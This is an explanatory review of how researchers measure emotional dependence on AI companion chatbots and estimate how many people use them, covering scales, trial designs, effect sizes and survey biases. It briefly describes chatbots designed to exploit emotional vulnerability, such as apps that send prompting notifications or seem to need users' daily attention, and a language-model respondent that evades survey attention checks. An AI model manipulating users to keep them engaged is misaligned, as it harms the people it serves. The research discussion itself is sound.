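# How studies measure emotional dependence on AI companions and their power to persuade

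## AI companions and the effects being measured

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some are built for this purpose, such as Replika, an app from the company Luka that remembers earlier chats and can take the role of a friend or romantic partner. Many other people find company in general assistants such as ChatGPT, which they may have first used for practical tasks. Researchers are mainly concerned that people may come to depend on the chatbot emotionally and that it may change what they believe and do. Studies of either concern can reach opposite answers without contradicting each other, because they often measure different outcomes or compare the chatbot with different things.

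### Which chatbots count

Researchers define AI companions differently. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five widely used companion apps, covers only products marketed as companions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review by Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), includes any conversational agent that allows repeated emotional interaction and that people use, or companies market, as a friend, confidant, partner or coach. The wider definition suits questions about dependence better, since a person may start with practical requests and gradually move to emotional disclosure, however the app is marketed.

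Studying only products labelled as AI companions would also miss most of the behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more people reported using general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%) than AI designed for companionship (5%). Users' answers also depend on the question. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship freely. *Digital Companionship* (2025) suggests that companion and assistant uses lie along a continuum.

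Therapeutic chatbots differ somewhat from open-ended companions. Woebot, for example, delivers structured exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Li and colleagues keep trials of such programs separate from evidence on companions, because a finding that a fixed course of exercises eases depression is weak evidence about the effects of months of free conversation.

Legislators tend to define companions by what a system can do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts customer-service bots, narrowly limited video-game characters and simple voice-activated speakers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots. Twelve American states had passed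 such laws by September 2026, and five of them use broader wording that covers any bot simulating human conversation, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). A study confined to Replika users may therefore concern only a small part of what a statute regulates.

### Dependence, problematic use, loneliness and persuasion

Emotional dependence is a felt need for the chatbot, with distress when it is unavailable. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies, describes dependent users as people who spend more and more time with the system, regard it as essential to daily life and feel bad when something restricts their access. Dependence is different from enjoyment. Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from psychology between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives,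 and "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but a person can keep wanting something that no longer gives much pleasure.

Other writers use the same terms more narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a company post on safety training, describes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations as a sign of concerning "emotional reliance". Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reserves "dependence" for cases of impaired control or harm to a person's functioning. Someone who would miss a chatbot badly, but who sleeps, works and sees friends as before, is emotionally dependent in the ordinary sense of feeling a need for it, but would not meet Yan's standard. There is also no official diagnosis of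 addiction to social chatbots, so a high dependence score is not a medical finding.

Problematic use is use that is hard to control and harms other parts of life. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) traces the idea to research on gaming and smartphones, where the signs include preoccupation, failure to control time spent, and neglect of work or former interests. Problematic use can occur without any bond with the chatbot. For example, a student who cannot stop generating stories before three in the morning may feel nothing for the chatbot.

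Loneliness is the distress of having less social contact than one wants, or less satisfying contact. A person can live alone without feeling lonely or feel lonely in a crowded house, so many studies measure time spent with other people as a separate outcome.

A persuasion effect is the change that a conversation with the chatbot causes in a person's beliefs, intentions or actions. The term applies whatever the means or purpose, so using accurate facts to talk a smoker into quitting counts as persuasion. Manipulation is a narrower term. Li and colleagues use "affective manipulation" for designs or responses that exploit emotional vulnerability to steer what people choose, how long they stay or what they disclose.

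Hours of use do not measure any of these effects. A translator may work with a chatbot all day and stop without difficulty, while someone else may talk to one for ten minutes at bedtime and be unable to sleep without it. Suh and colleagues stress that heavy use can remain purposeful and controlled. *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, by contrast, describes the person who doubts a chatbot's answers but still struggles to limit the time spent with it. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, also hold that high usage alone cannot explain how people fare. A single conversation might be enough to persuade someone. Time spent may well be a cause or a symptom of dependence, but researchers can only find out if they measure the two separately.

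### The comparison nobody can observe

Suppose a man whose wife died three months ago talks to a chatbot every night and scores high on a loneliness questionnaire. He may have been lonely first and gone looking for company. The nightly conversations may have replaced phone calls to his daughter and made him lonelier. Or his wife's death may have both made him lonely and left him with empty evenings, which the chatbot fills without affecting his loneliness. His score would be the same in each case. More than one explanation may also be true, since loneliness may lead someone to a chatbot that then makes them more isolated.

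To know what the chatbot did to him, one would need his score in a world where everything else was the same and he had no chatbot. Statisticians call this missing comparison a counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. A survey of other people does not supply it. Say that chatbot users average 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale and non-users average 4. The gap of 2 points is a sum:

observed gap = effect of the chatbot on its users + gap that would exist without the chatbot

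The survey is consistent with three possibilities. If the users would have averaged 6 without the chatbot, it had no effect. If they would have averaged 4, it added 2 points of loneliness. If they would have averaged 7, it reduced their loneliness by a point, even though they are still lonelier than non-users.

The bereavement in this example is a confounder, meaning something that affects both chatbot use and the outcome and so creates a misleading link between them. Researchers can compare bereaved users with bereaved non-users, and do the same for age, income or illness, but only for the confounders they measured. Following the same man over time has limited value, because grief often eases by itself. Scores can also change through regression to the mean, in which people who enter a study with extreme scores tend to have less extreme ones later, whatever they did in between. Phang, Lampe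 and colleagues raise this problem about their own data in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

Randomisation also deals with the unmeasured confounders. A randomised trial assigns each participant by chance to one of several groups, called arms. With enough participants, each arm has about the same proportion of people who are bereaved, shy or unemployed, or who have traits nobody recorded. If average loneliness later differs by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what the arms received. The result is still an average, so it does not show whether the widower himself would have been better off.

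Randomisation also protects only comparisons between the groups that were randomly assigned. Phang and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and to different conversation tasks, for 28 days. Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the required time. Randomisation therefore protects a comparison of text with voice, but a comparison of heavy users with light users has no more protection than it would in a survey.

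Assigning participants to use a chatbot in a particular way can distort the behaviour under study. Trials often lose some ecological validity, which is how closely a study's conditions match ordinary use. Phang and colleagues note that their participants had to accept a voice they might not have chosen, and some had to discuss topics that may not have interested them. They expect this to have reduced emotional use, most of which is voluntary in ordinary life. Participants may also change their answers because they guess what the researchers expect, which is known as a demand effect. Company records of everyday use capture natural behaviour, but researchers cannot control who does what.

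### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Even a flawless trial can show only how its own groups compare. The exact comparison a study is meant to estimate is called its estimand, and research on AI companions has four common ones.

The broadest comparison is between any chatbot use and none. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported on a French experiment with 12,365 adults, half of whom were assigned to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest lived as usual. This is close to the widower's question but not quite the same, because people living as usual in the 2020s may open ChatGPT on their own. Suh and colleagues describe an earlier five-week experiment in which the comparison group explicitly went on using the internet and AI as usual. Such a trial estimates the effect of adding assigned emotional conversations to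 ordinary life. If many people in the comparison group already confide in a chatbot, the difference between the groups will understate the effect of having one at all.

A second estimand is the difference in outcomes between chatbot designs. Kirk and colleagues gave participants versions of the same model that differed in relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that tends to build a bond, such as claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. Because everyone in such a trial talks to a chatbot, researchers can learn whether a warmer design creates more attachment than a colder one, but not whether either is better or worse than no chatbot. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own trial, which had no arm without AI.

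Researchers may instead compare heavier use with lighter use. Ideally, they would assign some people ten minutes a day and others an hour. Far more often, they group people by how much they chose to use the chatbot, which allows confounding because a bad month can increase both chatbot use and distress. The effect may also depend on the amounts compared. Going from no use to ten minutes a day could help a person who would be harmed by going from two hours to three.

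Finally, a study can take the chatbot away from people who already use it and compare them with users who keep it. Existing users have formed habits and perhaps let friendships lapse, so removing the app does not return them to how they would be had they never installed it. This comparison is therefore not the reverse of the first. Distress in the first week may reflect the loss itself and fade by the second month. Existing users are also a selected group, since people who disliked the chatbot have mostly stopped using it.

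The same product can look harmless on one of these comparisons and harmful on another. The table gives invented loneliness scores for a hypothetical, affectionate AI companion, on a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more loneliness.

| Comparison | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Companion against no chatbot, new users | 5.0 against 5.0 | 0 |
| Affectionate design against a plainer one | 5.0 against 4.6 | +0.4 |
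| Two hours a day against twenty minutes | 5.5 against 4.8 | +0.7 |
| First week after removal against continued access | 5.8 against 5.0 | +0.8 |

The company could truthfully report that its product does not make new users lonelier on average. Without contradicting the company, a critic could truthfully reply that a plainer version would have left them less lonely and that existing users suffer when they lose access. A designer choosing how affectionate the chatbot should be needs the figure in the second row, while a government that wants to cut off existing users needs the figure in the last row and some idea of how long the distress lasts.

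### The size of an effect

Studies use questionnaires with different scales, so a difference of 2 points may be large on one and trivial on another. Researchers therefore often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose the chatbot group ends a trial with an average loneliness score of 42, the other group averages 40, and the standard deviation is 10. The standardised effect is (42 − 40) / 10 = 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group is then lonelier than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

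These labels depend on how much scores vary within the sample. The same 2-point change would give an effect of 0.4 in a more uniform sample with a standard deviation of 5. An average can also hide a large harm to a few people. If one person in fifty became 10 points lonelier and the others did not change, the average would rise by 0.2 points, a standardised effect of only 0.02 with a standard deviation of 10. Phang and colleagues consider this pattern likely for general-purpose chatbots, where a small share of users accounts for most emotional use.

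### The kinds of study

The evidence on dependence and persuasion comes from several kinds of study, many of which rely on questionnaires for their outcomes.

- A one-off survey asks people about their chatbot use and their feelings at a single moment.
- A repeated survey returns to the same people weeks or months later to see whether use or distress rose first.
- Studies of usage logs and donated conversations examine what people did and wrote, sometimes before and after a company changed its product.
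- A single-session experiment assigns people by chance to a chatbot conversation or another activity and measures them straight afterwards.
- Longer trials assign chatbot use for several weeks, against ordinary life or against a different activity.
- In a design trial, everyone gets a chatbot and chance determines how it behaves.
- A withdrawal experiment asks existing users to stop, or a company removes a feature from a random share of accounts.
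- Persuasion experiments compare people's opinions or choices after a chatbot has argued for something with those of people who had a neutral conversation or none.

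## How emotional dependence is measured

Most studies of emotional dependence ask people how much they agree with statements about themselves, then average the ratings. A student who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline may give the same answer as a widower who misses his nightly conversation with a chatbot. To interpret the scores, readers therefore need to know where the statements came from and what besides emotional dependence could lead someone to agree with them.

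### Four questionnaires

The nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) comes from research on dependence on other people, and researchers have adapted it to chatbots. Fang and colleagues used it in their four-week trial of ChatGPT, with scores from 1 to 5. The items cover distress at separation from the chatbot and the sense of needing it. A typical item, paraphrased, would be that the person feels uneasy when they can't talk to the chatbot. This is close to the everyday meaning of emotional dependence. But needing a chatbot may not feel the same as needing a spouse, so researchers have to check again that items written about people also work for chatbots.

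The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) is based on the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5-TR, the American psychiatric manual, according to Dagnino and colleagues. Besides the signs of problematic use described earlier, those criteria include distress when unable to play. With ChatGPT in place of the game, a typical item would be that the person has tried to use it less and failed. Fang and colleagues measured problematic use alongside the ADS-9 to distinguish feeling a need for the chatbot from being unable to control how much one uses it.

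Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, built their questionnaire partly from interviews. They asked 64 Chinese students to rate how dependent they felt on conversational AI on a nine-point scale, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. Using the interviews and existing addiction scales, they wrote 51 statements and collected usable answers from 547 students. They then cut the list to 20 with factor analysis, a method that groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

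The 20 statements form four dimensions. Uncontrollability covers frequent and growing use that the person struggles to limit. Withdrawal symptoms are the unpleasant feelings after a server crash, network fault or time limit cuts off access. Mood modification means using the chatbot to feel better. Negative impact covers conflict with relationships and other activities, along with a decline in social skills and mental effort.

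The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale is shorter, with eight items. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) translated it into Spanish and tested it on 200 students in Paraguay. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7, so totals range from 8 to 56. The items ask, for example, whether they would feel anxious without chatbots, need to open one before starting work, or seek its help even with tasks they could easily do alone. The scale has no clinical cut-off, so a total shows only whether a student scored higher or lower than others.

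### Reliability, validity and invariance

A reliable scale gives consistent results. Researchers usually report a figure called Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely the answers to different items move together:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total score would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. In the Paraguayan data, the eight item variances add up to about 25.6, and the variance of the total score is about 112.4. Alpha is then 8/7 × (1 − 25.6/112.4), or about 0.88, slightly above the 0.83 that Barrios and colleagues report. Both values are good by the usual convention, which treats 0.7 as acceptable. For the 20-item scale, Chen and colleagues report 0.96 in their later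 samples.

A high alpha is easy to achieve, since a questionnaire with eight nearly identical questions will have one. Alpha also doesn't show whether a person who scores high today would do so again in two weeks, and neither team reports giving its scale to the same people twice. Without repeat scores, a researcher measuring change over a month could mistake ordinary fluctuation for growing or fading dependence.

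Construct validity, the harder requirement, means that a score reflects the thing in the scale's name. Researchers check that scores correlate with measures of related things and are reasonably distinct from measures of different things. Chen and colleagues found that total scores correlated at 0.51 with social media addiction, 0.35 with loneliness and 0.39 with insecure attachment, a tendency to worry about closeness or avoid it. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) These figures are plausible for a dependence scale, but the scale's dimensions differ in how strongly they correlate with insecure attachment. The correlation was 0.44 for withdrawal symptoms and 0.53 for negative impact, but only 0.11 for uncontrollability and 0.10 for mood modification. Two students with the same total may therefore have quite different problems.

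Withdrawal symptoms and negative impact also overlap more than Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Under their own rule, the correlation between two dimensions should stay below a figure for each dimension that reflects how closely that dimension's items are related. These two correlate at 0.77, above the figure of 0.75 for negative impact. Negative impact correlates at 0.78 with difficulties in friendships and 0.79 with difficulties in the family. Part of each correlation arises because the negative-impact items also concern trouble in relationships, so the results are weaker evidence that dependence damages relationships than they appear.

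The eight-item scale has the opposite problem, since Barrios and colleagues found that its scores correlated only weakly with anxiety (0.07) and depressive symptoms (0.10). Students who screened positive for anxiety scored about 3 points higher than the rest, but the link disappeared once the team adjusted for age, sex, university and field of study. Dependence on chatbots may have little to do with general distress, or the scale may have mostly measured use for studying, since three-quarters of the students used chatbots mainly for academic questions or written assignments and only 5% mainly for emotional support. *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025) describes a similar result from a survey of more than 1,000 adults, most of whom used chatbots for purposes other than entertainment. Depression was weakly linked to dependence on chatbots but strongly linked to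 dependence on the internet and smartphones.

Comparisons between groups also need measurement invariance, which means that equally dependent people tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. If men were readier than women to admit that they cannot stop, for example, they would score higher without being more dependent. Chen and colleagues found that male students did score higher on all four dimensions, but they report no invariance results, although they mention such tests in the heading of their second study. The difference may be real, or it may come from how men and women interpret the statements. The same problem can arise within one group over time, if a month of daily conversations changes what people understand by "needing" a chatbot.

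### Attachment, addiction and reliance on a tool

The ADS-9 comes closest to measuring an emotional bond, and the other three scales mix it with other things. Chen and colleagues heard about "virtual intimacy" in their interviews and wrote five items about it, but it is not a dimension of their final scale. The eight-item scale asks respondents whether they would find it hard to get information without chatbots, which may be true of someone who has no emotional bond with one.

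Even the ADS-9 may measure some practical reliance. Fang and colleagues found that, among people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day, time was more strongly linked to emotional dependence when the assigned topics were impersonal than when participants chose their own. People might form a bond while discussing history and technology, but the scale may also have measured how much they had come to rely on ChatGPT for answers.

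Dagnino and colleagues found such mixtures throughout the literature on problematic AI use. They compared what each of the 37 studies they reviewed claimed to measure with the wording of its questionnaire items, where they could obtain it. One scale combined difficulty in stopping, seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend and preferring it for finding information. Another, which at least five further studies have used, includes the fear of becoming obsolete. One study of Replika borrowed seven items from a questionnaire on fast-food addiction. Of the eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence, three measured it as an emotional relationship and five relied on addiction frameworks. Two studies of "AI dependence" may therefore disagree because they measured different things.

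The reviewers also warn against treating all reliance as a problem, since people have long depended on calculators and search engines to save effort. The reviewers consider use problematic when it involves impairment, loss of control or distress, but many of the scales measure only frequency or preference.

The strict psychological definition of attachment requires more than any of these measures cover. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them for comfort in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. A questionnaire about missing the chatbot measures distress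 at separation but leaves out most of the other features.

Impram and Szabo's team examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that people's involvement ranges along a wide spectrum. This leaves open whether such bonds exist, because a study that did not test for a secure base, for example, could not have found one. The set of studies was also small and incomplete, and the team had to reconstruct it because the records of their original search were lost.

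Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by measuring the bond and the loss of control separately. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study that used one questionnaire on the strength of the emotional bond and another on problematic use, with items such as trying and failing to cut back. People who worried more about rejection reported more problematic use. According to Dolan, part of this link was associated with a stronger bond with the AI, and part was independent of the bond. The study could not have separated these two parts with a single combined score.

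### The dispute over addiction

Critics of the addiction model object to how researchers built the scales. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* counts at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and places them in a long history of panics about new technology. It argues that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harm and impaired control, not just intensive or habitual use. The scales also risk being circular, because if researchers rewrite the symptoms of addiction as statements about a chatbot, many heavy users will agree with some of them whether or not they are addicted. For example, growing use counts as "tolerance" in a drug user, but a chatbot user may just have found more things to do with it.

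Dagnino and colleagues add that the model may not capture what is new about chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, a gambling machine does not adapt to the player's mood or simulate understanding. Criteria designed for gambling therefore leave out changes such as a growing preference for the chatbot's company over other people's.

Defenders of the model worry that a stricter standard would overlook some people. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes a behavioural addiction framework because clinical observations suggest that intensive chatbot use may destabilise vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. These observations justify further investigation, but they cannot establish how often this happens or whether the chatbot was the cause. Shen (2026) agrees that researchers should not treat everyday behaviour as an illness, but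 also sees a danger in leaving real problems undiagnosed.

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret users' distress. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal. But people also grieve when a friend moves away, and few would call that a symptom of addiction. Distinguishing withdrawal from ordinary grief would require knowing whether the users had already lost control of their use or suffered harm from it, which their reaction to the loss cannot show.

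There is a good case for continuing to measure dependence even if the addiction label turns out to be wrong. A company that plans to retire a chatbot needs to know how many users would be distressed, whether or not their use has harmed them. A continuous score can also detect a rise in users' felt need before their lives have suffered, which makes it useful in trials that last only weeks. This case holds only if researchers measure impairment separately and do not treat a high score as proof of harm.

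### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues define dependence by a mismatch between how much people want an experience and how much they like it, rather than by a list of symptoms. In their trial, they measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate how likeable and engaging they found the model, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by separation distress, the sadness participants reported each week when the conversations ended.

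Suppose Ana grows fonder of a chatbot over a month, with her liking rising from 70 to 80 and her sadness at parting from 20 to 30. Ben's sadness also rises by 10 points, but his liking falls from 70 to 55. A questionnaire about separation alone would show the same change in both. By the wanting and liking definition, only Ben shows a sign of dependence, because enjoyment no longer explains why he wants to continue.

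The definition usefully excludes people who return to a chatbot simply because they enjoy it, but the measurement is its weak point. Sadness at an ending is not quite the same as a drive to go back. Falling enjoyment may also be harmless. Kirk and colleagues note that novelty fades in healthy human relationships while the attachment deepens, but they consider the pattern with chatbots more worrying because participants' sense of being understood also declined.

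Chance can also produce rising wanting and falling liking. If the two ratings were unrelated and drifted up or down at random, about a quarter of people would show this pattern, so the direction of change cannot show that a particular person is dependent. Comparing how common this dependency profile is in different arms of a randomised trial, as Kirk and colleagues did, is more informative. Someone who became dependent years ago, and whose ratings have since settled, would not show the pattern.

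### Behaviour as evidence

People may not know how much they need a chatbot until they lose it, or may be embarrassed to admit it. Observing their behaviour can reveal dependence that questionnaires miss, although each kind of behaviour has other possible causes.

One simple measure is how soon people return after a break. A person who opens the app within minutes of regaining access may have missed it badly, or may have had work to finish. The app's design can also bring people back. Iyer describes chatbots that send notifications when they start a conversation. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* mentions others that unlock new features for frequent visitors or appear to need the user's daily attention. Users of these chatbots may return quickly as much because of prompting or a sense of obligation as because of a need for comfort.

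Outages and product updates show how people react to a loss or change they did not volunteer for. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality. Such events have high ecological validity because nobody staged them for a study. But the users who post publicly about an update are probably the most upset, and researchers cannot tell from their posts what share of all users they represent. Company records can help, for example by showing how often each user tried to log in during an outage, and automated classifiers can search conversations for signs of distress.

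A stronger test is whether people will give something up to keep access. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and those who did also reported more separation distress. A researcher could instead ask how much money someone would accept to go without the chatbot for a week. A translator might demand a large sum because of lost earnings, so the price alone does not indicate an emotional need. Offering an equally capable replacement would help to separate practical need from emotional need, because people who depend on the chatbot as a tool would accept the replacement, while those who value the relationship itself would want the familiar personality and shared history.

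Researchers can also look at where people turn when they are in trouble. A woman who used to ring her sister after a bad day and now talks only to a chatbot may be coming to depend on it instead of her sister. Another person may confide in a chatbot because they have nobody to ring. A single measure of social contact would give both people the same low score, so a study of help-seeking needs to record what human support each person had before they began using the chatbot.

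### How an average can hide a small group

After participants' first week with ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues found an average emotional dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.73. They describe this level as minimal, which is fair for the average, but some participants could still have had high scores. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 people with the same average and standard deviation.

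| Dependence score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 646 | 690 |
| 2 | 306 | 170 |
| 3 | 0 | 140 |
| 4 | 48 | 0 |

The average for group A is (646 × 1 + 306 × 2 + 48 × 4) / 1,000 = 1.45. For group B it is (690 × 1 + 170 × 2 + 140 × 3) / 1,000, which is also 1.45. Nobody in group B scores above the middle of the scale, while 48 people in group A report a strong need for the chatbot. A service with ten million users like those in group A would have 480,000 such people.

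Real scores can have a similar shape. In the Paraguayan study, "strongly disagree" was the most common answer to every item and the average total was about 22, yet at least one student scored 55 out of 56. Researchers can reveal such high scorers by publishing the full distribution along with the average. They can also report the share of participants above a given score, but any single threshold is arbitrary while the scales have no validated cut-off, so it is safer to report the share for several thresholds.

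## Questionnaire surveys, taken once or repeated

Counting how many people use AI companions is the simplest task for a questionnaire, but even this has proved difficult. Recent estimates for American adults range from 4% to 35%, although the surveys behind those two figures took place within three months of each other.

### How many people use AI companions

The lowest estimate comes from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, for which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults whether they used chatbots and, if so, whether they ever did so for companionship. The highest comes from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults. Quinnipiac University (2026) also asked Americans about companionship, as did AP-NORC in an earlier poll of 1,437 adults, reported by the news outlet Cheddar. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions*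 (2026), which shares its title with the 2025 study mentioned earlier, used a much broader definition, counting anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven personal or recreational purposes.

Three sources give separate figures for young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in 16 countries. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's results for American teenagers. Shimabukuro's review of the Elon survey gives figures from Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology.

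| Survey | People and date | Behaviour the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults, March 2026 | Have used AI tools for companionship | 5% |
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
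| AP-NORC (Cheddar) | US adults, July 2025 | Have used AI for companionship | Just under 20% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet, May 2026 | Any of seven purposes, including amusement, in the past six months | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults, published 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Verasight | US adults, May 2026 | Have ever used AI companion apps | 35% |
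| Pew (Silberling) | US teenagers, published February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media (Shimabukuro) | Ages 9 to 17, published June 2026 | Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | Over a third of the 86% who use AI |
| Gallup (Gault) | Ages 15 to 22, published November 2026 | Have used AI as a companion | 33% |

Elon University's 27% looks irreconcilable with Pew's 4%, but the two surveys nearly agree once the purposes match. Of the people Elon counted, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters and 20% for company when lonely. Multiplying by 27% turns these into shares of all adults who use the internet:

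company when lonely: 0.27 × 0.20 = 5.4%

personal advice: 0.27 × 0.38 = 10.3%

Pew's closest figures are 4% and 10%. Most of the gap therefore comes from Elon's wider definition, particularly its inclusion of amusement. Shimabukuro points out that Elon did not report how many people qualified through amusement alone. Up to 62% could have, since only the 38% who sought personal advice certainly had another reason. Of the people Elon calls "AI companion users", 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or calculator.

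Many respondents to the Verasight poll probably counted ChatGPT as a companion app, which would make its figure too high. In the British sample, only 5% had used AI designed for companionship, and Pew found that 3% of Americans used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps. In another Verasight poll on the same day, 40% of respondents had never interacted with a chatbot. If both Verasight polls are right, more than half of chatbot users have tried a companion app, which seems unlikely.

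Survey estimates also depend on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Only 8% of Kirk and colleagues' participants used AI for company or support weekly, and 4% daily. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that up to 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions, nearly six times Pew's figure for emotional support or advice. A teenager who once tried a character app for fun could count towards the first figure but not the second.

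Definitions only partly explain why survey estimates differ. Pew and AP-NORC both asked about companionship, and AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* describes a randomly recruited panel like Pew's. Yet AP-NORC's estimate was more than four times as high, even though it came seven months earlier, when fewer people used chatbots. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, which may have brought voice assistants to mind, while Pew asked only people who had already said they used chatbots. It is unclear whether this explains the whole gap.

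Counting the people who would be upset to lose a chatbot is also hard. Elon University asked survey respondents who used AI companions how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. 24% said they would miss it a lot, and another 40% said a bit. When asked whether they would feel a personal loss, 38% agreed. Depending on which answers count, between 6% and 17% of American internet users would feel the loss of their chatbot. These figures don't measure emotional dependence, because people can miss something without needing it.

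### Who answers, and what they remember

Even a carefully recruited panel leaves out most of the people approached for it. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered its recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% did, and 40% of those who joined were still active in February 2026. Of the active members Pew contacted, 87% completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

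Pollsters compensate by giving more weight to people from groups that answered less often. For Elon University's survey, YouGov matched members of its online panel to census data on gender, age, race and education, then adjusted for region, home ownership and vote in the 2024 presidential election. YouGov did not include loneliness or enthusiasm for technology, so the weighting can't correct for them. If 5% of adults confided in chatbots and were twice as likely as other people to complete a survey about AI, they would make up 10 of every 105 respondents, and the survey would show 9.5%. The published margin of error, 1.6 percentage points for Pew's full sample, covers only random sampling error, not this kind of bias.

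Differences in who answers may help explain why surveys disagree even about ordinary use. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49% ever used a chatbot. Use was growing, but probably not fast enough to account for the gap.

Respondents also have to remember what they did and decide how to classify it. A man who asked ChatGPT about his divorce one night in January may have forgotten by June, or may count it as legal advice. Another may mistakenly place a conversation from last year within the past six months. These errors may not cancel out, and donated chats from Character.AI users suggest that people under-report emotional use.

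Some pollsters also ask people how chatbots have affected them. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% of respondents said that chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% that chatbots had worsened it, and 45% that nothing had changed. Among the chatbot users in Pew's survey, 13% thought chatbots helped their relationships with other people and 15% thought chatbots hurt those relationships. These answers are useful as a record of what people believe, but respondents can only guess what would have happened without the chatbots.

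### Answers written by AI

In surveys that pay members of online panels, a participant can now let a language model fill in the questionnaire, or someone can run a program that poses as many participants and collects the fees. Researchers usually guard against this with attention checks, questions on which respondents must pick a specified answer to show that they are reading. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) at Boston Children's Hospital used such checks in a survey about AI chatbots and withheld payment from anyone who failed them.

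Attention checks catch careless respondents and simple bots, but they no longer stop a capable language model. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and could keep its answers consistent with an invented person's age, education and circumstances. The experiment shows that fake respondents can go undetected, but it does not establish how common they are in any particular survey.

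A few fakes can badly distort an estimate of something rare. Suppose 4% of real respondents use chatbots for companionship, but programs supply 5% of the answers and say yes half the time. The survey would then show:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50% = 6.3%

That is more than 50% higher than the true figure. If the programs' answers also tended to indicate high loneliness, they would create a link between loneliness and AI companions that did not exist among the real respondents.

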